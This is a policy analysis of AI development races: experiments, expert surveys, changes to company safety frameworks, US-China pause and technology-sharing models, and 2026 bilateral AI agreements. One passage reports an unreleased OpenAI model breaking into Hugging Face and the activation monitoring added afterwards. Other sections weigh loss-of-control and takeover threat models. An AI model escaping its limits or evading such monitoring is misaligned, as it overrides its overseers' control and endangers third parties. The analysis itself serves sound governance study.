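The result about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.3 times as high for a player one step behind as for a player who was level. This difference is statistically significant if the analysis accounts for each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those in front were estimated to be more likely to repeat it. In the type of analysis the researchers registered in advance, the effects of the rival's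 last move and of falling behind both narrowly miss significance.

Every group in the experiment was racing. Without a comparison group that developed the technology alone, the results can show how people behave during a race, but they can't show that racing made them less careful. The payoffs also differ from the ones that worry policymakers. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt many others, and two careless players earned twice as much per round as two careful ones. Companies also have lawyers, customers and boards, and much more at stake than the £2 in the experiment.

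The experiment is more useful for forming a hypothesis about companies and states than for measuring how they behave. Raising the maximum danger from 60 to 90 per cent made no visible difference, but a rival's conduct seemed to matter. If developers behave the same way, credible news that rivals are being careful would do more to make them careful than another warning about the risks.

### What 272 experts believe

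Many specialists think competition is dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over the next five years.

"Competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest severity rating, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as they were. In a second scenario, with practical countermeasures in place, that chance fell to between 5 and 10 per cent. Five of the other 23 risks stayed above 10 per cent, and none fell below 5 per cent. The experts apparently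 thought ordinary policy could reduce the danger from racing.

These numbers summarise what experts believe and, as Saeri and colleagues note, are not calibrated to real-world frequencies. The definition of competitive dynamics already included an increased risk that developers release unsafe systems, so an expert who doubted that racing has this effect could express the doubt only by giving a low score. The survey is also not fully independent of the experiment, because Han is one of the survey's many named authors, some of whom served on the panel. The survey is good evidence that the worry is widespread among specialists, but they were no better placed than anyone else to know what developers would do without rivals.

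### Safeguards that depend on a rival

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for deciding what tests and safeguards a model needs. Two of these frameworks now make some safeguards depend on what competitors do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its own requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

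The clause is based on the idea that a safeguard does less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Someone with no interest in OpenAI's sales could accept that argument, so the clause alone doesn't prove a commercial motive. But it does give the least careful developer some influence over the others. If every company adopted the same rule, each could lower its safeguards towards the weakest company's and still truthfully say it was safer.

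Because OpenAI must announce a change, outsiders should be able to see when it uses the clause. However, when OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether ordinary safeguards are good enough, it also takes into account the risk other companies' models already pose. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce that judgement publicly.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its first policy, in 2023, contained a promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The third version dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), updated in July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes some commitments conditional on competitors:

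| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
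| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The second row describes how a player in an assurance game behaves. The table leaves out the case that worries people most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in situations the table doesn't cover, but it does not promise to.

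### Was competition the reason?

Anthropic's explanations for the change differ in emphasis. To Business Insider it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave a longer account with three causes:

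- **Ambiguous tests.** Models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had already appeared.
- **Politics.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway at the US federal level.
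- **Requirements that one company can't meet.** The strictest standard for protecting a model from theft would probably need help from national security agencies.

If Anthropic were the only AI developer in the world, its tests would be just as ambiguous, and it still couldn't stop the most capable spies by itself. But it would have had little reason to give up its promise to pause, because waiting for better tests would have taken time and reduced its revenue without helping a rival. Competition is therefore a good explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge once it became hard to keep, but a poor one for the difficulty itself.

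Anthropic was also responding to a race that it expected. It argues that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", but adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It had introduced its previous safeguards alone and, by its own account, at reasonable cost. Anthropic therefore dropped its pledge for fear of falling behind, before any rival had forced it to, as theoretical models of races predict. Dropping the pledge did not require an immediate change to any AI model or safeguard.

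Critics doubt that Anthropic's new commitments bind it to much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the company was in effect giving up hard barriers to releasing models and would rely on arguments that it judged reasonable itself. Thezvi also credited Anthropic with honesty for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking its rules just before a release.

### Smaller changes to testing

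Developers have also loosened several less prominent rules, and none of their stated reasons mentions rivals:

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic moved its full assessments from every three months of improvements to every six, or to a fourfold rise in effective computing power | Frequent testing left teams too little time for thorough testing |
| October 2024 | Anthropic dropped specific testing rules, such as using 1 per cent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities | Specific methods can go out of date |
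| April 2025 | OpenAI took persuasion off the list of risks covered by its framework | Persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard must stop | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger |

Each reason is plausible, and testing less often but more thoroughly may even improve safety. But a race would also cause a shortage of staff time, and a company without rivals could have hired more testers or released models more slowly. Anthropic made the last change in the same month that it first activated the relevant safeguards. It may have been correcting an unrealistic rule once staff had to apply it, or making a deadline easier to meet. The changelog doesn't show which, because a company would write much the same entry in either case.

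Companies can also dispute reports of cuts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What one safeguard costs

Few figures on safety spending are available. One comes from August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI then introduced automated monitoring that checks a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The company made it compulsory for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, on its most capable models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing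 power required.

The 20 per cent applies to the monitored activities, not to all of OpenAI's computing power. Still, it shows how tempting it can be to skip a safeguard. A developer that skipped this one could do the same training with about 17 per cent less computing power, or 20 per cent more training with the same amount.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. That suggests a mistake that a developer with no competitors could also have made, though a developer in a hurry has less time to find its mistakes. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was expected to update the framework before any model reached the "critical" level of danger. But OpenAI announced the rewrite after concluding that its forthcoming Astra model might already have reached that level in cyber capability.

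OpenAI's response to the incident is evidence against the simple view that racing always reduces safety work. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, put its largest training run on hold and accepted the burden of monitoring, while its rivals were free to continue. This suggests that a serious incident can outweigh the fear of falling behind, at least for a time. It is less reassuring that OpenAI took these steps only after the incident.

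### When safety pays

Competition can also reward responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" that works mainly through recruitment. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

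Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, but some outside evidence supports it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and California, New York and the EU later wrote the idea into law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework showing how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Rules like these weaken the effect of competition because every developer they cover has to meet them.

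Liability should also help, since a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. It works best for harm that a court can trace and the developer can afford to pay for, such as a break-in at another firm, and works badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue.

In the boldest act of restraint so far, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is compatible with the company's argument nine months earlier that it could not promise to stop alone, because a voluntary pause can end whenever the company chooses. A pause in general release also need not stop a company from training new models or using them internally. Still, the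 pause is hard to reconcile with the view that competition always forces developers to release as fast as they can. Amodei himself holds that commercial pressure to lower standards is "very real" and that the pressure to raise them only counteracts it.

### Are states really racing?

Evidence about companies doesn't settle whether governments are racing, but many politicians say they are. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Abiri (2025), collects examples from both governments and companies. President Trump attacked AI safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership, and OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri also cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that Beijing keeps its AI rules lenient to avoid holding back domestic firms.

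Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief rests on a false hope of a lasting lead, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He thinks the belief survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. If he is right, some governments that blame a rival for their light regulation would have regulated lightly anyway, and an agreement with that rival would not lead them to regulate more.

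Other researchers dispute the idea of an arms race. Abiri lists several, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race* (2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave had already written about the risks of race rhetoric in 2018, and Fernández Domingos and Han cite that work for the concern that such rhetoric may undermine cooperation on responsible development.

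In an assurance game, exaggerated accounts of the other side's haste could start a race that neither side wanted. But a false belief does this damage only if officials act on it, and they don't always. In 2025, for example, a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation failed in the US Congress, even though its supporters warned that America would lose to China without it.

The public record shows that American officials often cite rivalry with China as a reason to avoid rules, and some scholars see a similar calculation in Beijing. It does not show that either government would have required more safety work if the other had not existed, or that both are pursuing the same goal. The difference in goals matters because countries competing to sell and use AI can all gain at once, but they can't all gain a decisive military advantage.

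### The data that would settle it

For companies, the most useful record would be a dated history of each major model: when training ended, when safety testing began, how many days and staff the testing took, what the testers asked for and didn't get, and when the model came out. Researchers could then check whether testing shrinks when a rival's release is near. They would also need figures for the staff and computing power each company uses for safety work, with a common definition of that work, since one company may count monitoring as safety and another may count it as security.

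Even a perfect record would show only that racing and reduced safety work happen together. A better test would use events, such as a competitor's unexpected delay, that suddenly change the pressure from rivals without changing a company's costs or its beliefs about danger. Internal memos from the time of a decision would also help, because they would show whether managers discussed a rival's launch date or a new test result. Independent evaluators who work inside the companies could collect much of this evidence and publish it if their contracts allowed.

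The laboratory experiment would be easy to improve. Some participants could develop the technology without a rival, which would show the effect of competition. Others could start a random number of steps behind, which would separate the effect of lagging from the habits that made a player lag. A third version could make one player's setback hurt both players.

To study this in states, researchers would need cases in which officials weakened or waived a safety requirement, and the advice those officials had at the time about what the rival was doing. Researchers could then check that advice against later evidence about the rival's programme.

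Anthropic's pause is now a partial test of whether restraint by one developer slows the others, a question on which race models differ. If OpenAI and Google test their next models for longer before release than they did their previous ones, that would suggest it does, unless new laws or a new incident explain the delay. If they shorten their tests to win Anthropic's customers during the pause, that would be the clearest evidence yet that racing reduces safety work.

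## Should the leading country race or bargain?

In September 2026, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump ruled out slowing American AI development. He said the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the same month, the heads of several American AI companies endorsed pacing. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

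The full case for racing has five premises: the lead is real, it will last, the leader can use it to improve safety or security, the rival would not keep a deal, and a rival victory would be worse than the added risk of hurrying. Trump asserted the first two. Other supporters of racing have argued for the rest.

### A lead that others can copy

Estimates of the American lead differ, partly because people measure different things. Trump put it at a year or more but didn't say how he measured it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on deals between two AI powers, puts the follower six months behind, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Abiri's figures show a performance gap of only 2 per cent between American and Chinese systems. All three could be right, since a small gap in performance may still take months to close.

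A lead in AI is hard to keep because rivals can copy or sabotage the leader's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale. Only a company at the top level could withstand a priority operation by a well-resourced state. A state that steals a finished model catches up without paying to train it. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation), or sabotage the leader's data centres.

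Supporters of racing can reply that AI may soon speed up AI research so much (an "intelligence explosion") that a small lead becomes enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen and that better security might stop theft. But they argue that such fast progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no country would hold the advantage.

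A lead that rivals couldn't copy could also provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if spying works, the rival keeps pace, and if it fails, the rival has more reason to attack the leader's data centres before it is too late. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think the danger would grow, though, if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

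Copying also has an upside for a leader that wants to stop. In Gan's model, the follower learns partly from the leader, so it slows down as it closes the gap. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Gan took both numbers from the scenario as assumptions and calculated from them that the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by copying.

### What the leader could do with its lead

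Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead for extra safety work and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. If Gan's estimate of 12 months is about right, there would be time for some of this. But the plan works only if the government is willing to stop while it is ahead, and Trump has said that his is not. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would neither attack beforehand nor successfully resist American terms afterwards.

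Supporters of racing also argue that slowing down would hold back safety research, because researchers need the most capable models to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they learn less at every level of capability. Some dangers also need political solutions, such as an understanding that keeps the loser of the race from starting a war, and better models can't do much to speed up those negotiations.

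The security argument for racing depends on how much a lead is worth. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", though he now calls for pacing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country may need a very large lead to dominate a rival. A country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. The leading country would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks even a superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures. Even if he is wrong, Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people who controlled such a system would also have a decisive advantage over their own country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed.

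### Would China keep a deal?

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticised a proposed ban on superintelligence, arguing that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* The institute cited Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to reach superintelligence. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't show that China would break an agreement that bound both sides.

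Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest that it is trying to get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that skilled researchers still move between countries and that many of the best models are free to download. This evidence is public, so it can't rule out a secret programme. Dung also co-wrote both papers and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent studies would be.

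Even if China isn't racing today, it might be tempted to cheat later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine that temptation by revising the payoffs of a two-player game as their argument proceeds:

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
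| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race as a game that starts as a prisoner's dilemma and ends as an assurance game. They conclude that racing stops being the dominant choice once they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3. But even then, racing never does worse than holding back. Both choices earn 3 if the rival holds back, and racing earns 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on raising the value of mutual restraint to 5, and anyone who expects cooperation with China to achieve little has no reason to accept that number.

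If the final payoffs are right, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman use illustrative payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone, which lower the required chance to one in nine. They therefore think that checks on a deal don't have to be perfect. The worse a race would be for both sides, the less trust each needs. Their argument assumes that leaders understand the danger. They regard political will as a bigger obstacle than the technology for checking compliance.

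### Losing to China or losing control

Some supporters of racing accept that it is dangerous but think losing would be worse. An essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calls Chinese dominance in AI the "single greatest risk" of the technology.

Katzke and Futerman show how a cautious government could reach a similar view. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and expects that to lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead because building carries the lower risk.

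An agreement would reverse that decision if it cut the chance of China going ahead to below 10 per cent, even if cheating remained possible. New evidence that the American system was more dangerous than expected could also reverse it. Katzke and Futerman think the danger in a race would be high, because a superintelligence could dominate every rival only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

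The comparison also changes if one outcome is worse than the other. The physicist Arthur Compton said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk destroying the atmosphere with the first atomic test. Someone who shares his priorities would hold back even if a Chinese victory were much more likely than a catastrophe.

### Paying the laggard in technology

A leader that wants a deal could offer the country behind it some technology in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model such a pact between two states. Research in the model produces useful discoveries at random, and one of them will turn out to be transformative AI, which benefits the winner and harms the loser from then on. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states. The pact has four steps:

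1. The laggard stops its own research while the leader carries on.
2. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, the pact ends for good and the states compete again.
4. When the leader reaches transformative AI, it keeps that last discovery to itself.

The leader gains because it is certain to win. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

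Whether the leader and the laggard keep the pact depends on how many discoveries separate them. A laggard that is close behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader that is far ahead has little to fear and would rather not share its discoveries. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact works when the gap is two discoveries, but the laggard breaks it when the gap is one and the leader breaks it when the gap is three. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary discoveries are so valuable that a laggard would continue its research however far behind it was. When they are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a pact.

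Higher stakes can make the pact easier to keep. In Stafford and Trager's example, if the harm to the loser falls from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts the pact whatever the gap between them, but the leader never does, because it no longer fears losing enough to share.

"When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said in September. The leading country in this model does the same when the lagging country is too far behind to threaten it. If the American lead is smaller than Trump believes, he may be turning down a bargain that would serve American interests.

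Sharing technology with the laggard can persuade it to stop racing when offering money would fail. If the leader pays money but keeps its discoveries, the gap widens until the laggard can no longer race effectively and the leader has no reason to go on paying. A laggard that foresees this won't agree to stop. If the leader shares technology instead, the gap stays constant and the laggard can always threaten to start racing again.

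Stafford and Trager found that the pact can also hold, under some conditions, when one side keeps secrets. In one version, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. Secret research isn't worthwhile for the laggard if, for example, transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries and instead receives technology on a fixed schedule.

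Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first proposed only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, and the final text promised those countries help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that security guarantees also contributed, and that in some studies countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

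The comparison is weakest for transformative AI, where the stakes are highest. China would have to accept that the United States would get there first, and if China expected the winner to dominate it, older discoveries might not be enough compensation. The pact also doesn't limit how fast the leader may go. It removes the danger from the laggard's research, but the leader could still lose control of its own system.

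### When both states would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when two states would pause without payment. Each can race, with a 15 per cent risk that its victory turns into a catastrophe, or pause until it can develop superintelligence safely. Even if both pause, one of them eventually wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and, if the winner takes everything, 0 to the loser. Each state loses C in a catastrophe.

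The outcome depends on C and on the gap in capability. On the scale that measures this gap, a state that races against a paused rival gains 0.15. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the paper's formulas give these results:

| Gap | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
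| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Let C be how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good a safe victory would be. When the states are level, they can keep a mutual pause once C reaches 1.6, but until C exceeds 8.9, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. When the gap between them is 0.2, the leader can pause because it would probably win even if the laggard raced. The laggard races unless C is above 3.6, because racing improves its chance of winning. At or below that level, a promise of mutual restraint would fail even if the leader were sincere.

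A smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, level rivals can sustain a pause once C is above 0.8. Greater uncertainty about what superintelligence requires also makes a pause easier. Assuming that racing carries a 5 per cent risk instead of 15 makes it harder, because C then has to be above 2.9.

In practice, leaders act on their own estimate of C. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes as signs that governments take the danger more seriously than before, but says there is still limited room for a moratorium. Trump's refusal to slow down suggests that he either isn't convinced of the danger or thinks his rival would benefit more from a pause.

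### How long a pause can last

Two states may both prefer a pause, but each may worry that the other will secretly restart development. In Gan's model, each can gain by doing this, unlike in Katzke and Futerman's assurance game. The states therefore need to pay for monitoring that would catch a secret restart while the other state still has time to respond, which in the model means resuming its own development. They can sustain a pause if this monitoring costs no more than either of them gains from the agreement.

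The difficulty is that the time to respond keeps shrinking. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, so a follower that breaks the agreement can catch up faster the longer it has waited. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. As the time shrinks, the states need more monitoring, and once the catch-up time is below 6.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth:

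| Terms of the pause | How long the states can sustain it |
|---|---|
| Basic agreement | 18.9 months |
| Both also do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They can't start |

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts, because Gan assumed how much each country values the agreement. But they suggest that long pauses need much better terms than short ones. The AI Futures Project has proposed a verified pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, almost twice as long as the longest pause in the table.

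A pause is also harder to sustain between closely matched countries. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Stafford and Trager's pact also becomes difficult when the laggard is too close behind the leader.

Monitoring has another drawback that Gan leaves out. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI, so inspectors could check it without seeing much else. That seems doubtful while the same companies develop the most capable models and sell them commercially.

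Sabotage is an alternative to resuming the race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that tries. States would use cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could work for a while, but not permanently, because better algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. If data centres became too secure to hack, states could use only missiles, and one that wrongly suspected a rival of cheating might start a war.

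### What each deal requires of a government

A government that wants one of these deals needs powers that fit whatever would make the other side keep it:

| Deal | Why states would keep it | Powers they need |
|---|---|---|
| Technology in return for restraint | The leader fears a renewed race, and the laggard wants the next discovery | The leader must be able to obtain companies' discoveries and export them, and the laggard to stop its own developers |
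| Pause with monitoring | Each would catch a secret advance in time | To halt development, pay for monitoring, admit inspectors and restart quickly |
| Pause based on trust | Each prefers to pause if the other does | To halt development and show the other side that it has stopped |
| Exchange of safety research or warnings | Neither wants the other to lose control of its AI | To collect information from companies and send it abroad |

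Legislators who authorise a pause can easily overlook the power to end it. In Gan's model, any delay in responding uses up part of the time available. If a government needed three months to lift its own ban, the pause would hold only while the follower's catch-up time stayed above 9.9 months, instead of 6.9, so it would fail sooner. Legislators may therefore want to decide in advance who can end a pause and on what evidence.

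A government also has to be careful about combining a technology-sharing pact with a pause. Stafford and Trager's pact depends on sharing technology, but doing so during a pause would help the follower catch up and leave the leader less time to respond. Gan finds that limiting what the follower can copy gives the leader more time. A leader that wants a long pause should therefore share its safety research but guard the discoveries that make models more capable.

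Exchanging safety research requires the least trust, because a state benefits when its rival's AI is safer even if the rival gives nothing back. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety research may be harder to share without revealing secrets, since a method for controlling a model can also make it more useful. Officials would need enough technical knowledge to tell which methods are safe to share.

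## What have governments agreed, and what has been proposed?

No government has yet agreed with another to limit how fast its companies develop AI. In existing agreements, governments mostly commit to talks, warnings or shared principles, which barely hinder a country that wants to stay ahead. Politicians, scholars and company leaders have proposed much stricter agreements, and a government would need far more legal power to carry those out.

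### Declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The first summit on the safety of advanced AI took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration was non-binding and called for little beyond further meetings.

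At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. This went further than anything governments had promised each other, but it was also voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic, one of the 16, dropped its own pledge to pause, and no government had legal grounds to object.

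Later summits put less weight on safety. China and dozens of other countries signed the Paris statement of February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but it relied on voluntary cooperation and set no limits on developers.

### The September agreement between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most capable AI developers, now do their most important negotiating on AI with each other. Their officials held formal talks in Geneva in May 2024, and the current round began two years later, when President Trump visited China. He and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

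US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). They met on 20 September for about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of incidents such as security threats (Gulf News, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

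Trump and Xi approved the result in Washington later that week, and each government then published its own summary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appeared late on 25 September. The Chinese list of eight outcomes followed the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording, which differs slightly from the Chinese:

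| | American summary | Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | They agreed to establish one | The same |

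Washington and Beijing each wrote a press summary, but neither reads like a treaty or contains a duty precise enough for a court to apply. The two governments promised to meet again and to build a channel, but they set no date for the channel and named no office to run it. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1994, in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, that even the signed minutes of a meeting can bind the states that signed them, but here each government wrote its own summary in its own words.

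The United States and China also left unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the United States had proposed at the New York talks that the channel carry alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. That test would give the country where an incident happened a lot of discretion, because its own officials would decide whether a local company's accident threatened another country's security.

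At the same summit, the two militaries agreed on a more specific next step, a memorandum on crisis communication to be concluded "as soon as possible". Neither summary mentions a memorandum for AI incidents.

### A disputed name

Trump wants official American documents to say "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but it did not use the term in its own summary.

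Researchers use "superintelligence" (SI) for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything, while the US government now uses it for all AI. This difference would matter in a binding agreement, because an official who took the researchers' meaning could argue that an ordinary chatbot or hacking agent can't cause an "SI incident". Negotiators could avoid the problem by listing the events they want reported and leaving both "AI" and "superintelligence" out of the definition.

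### Did the November dialogue take place?

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of them. He still described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to set up.

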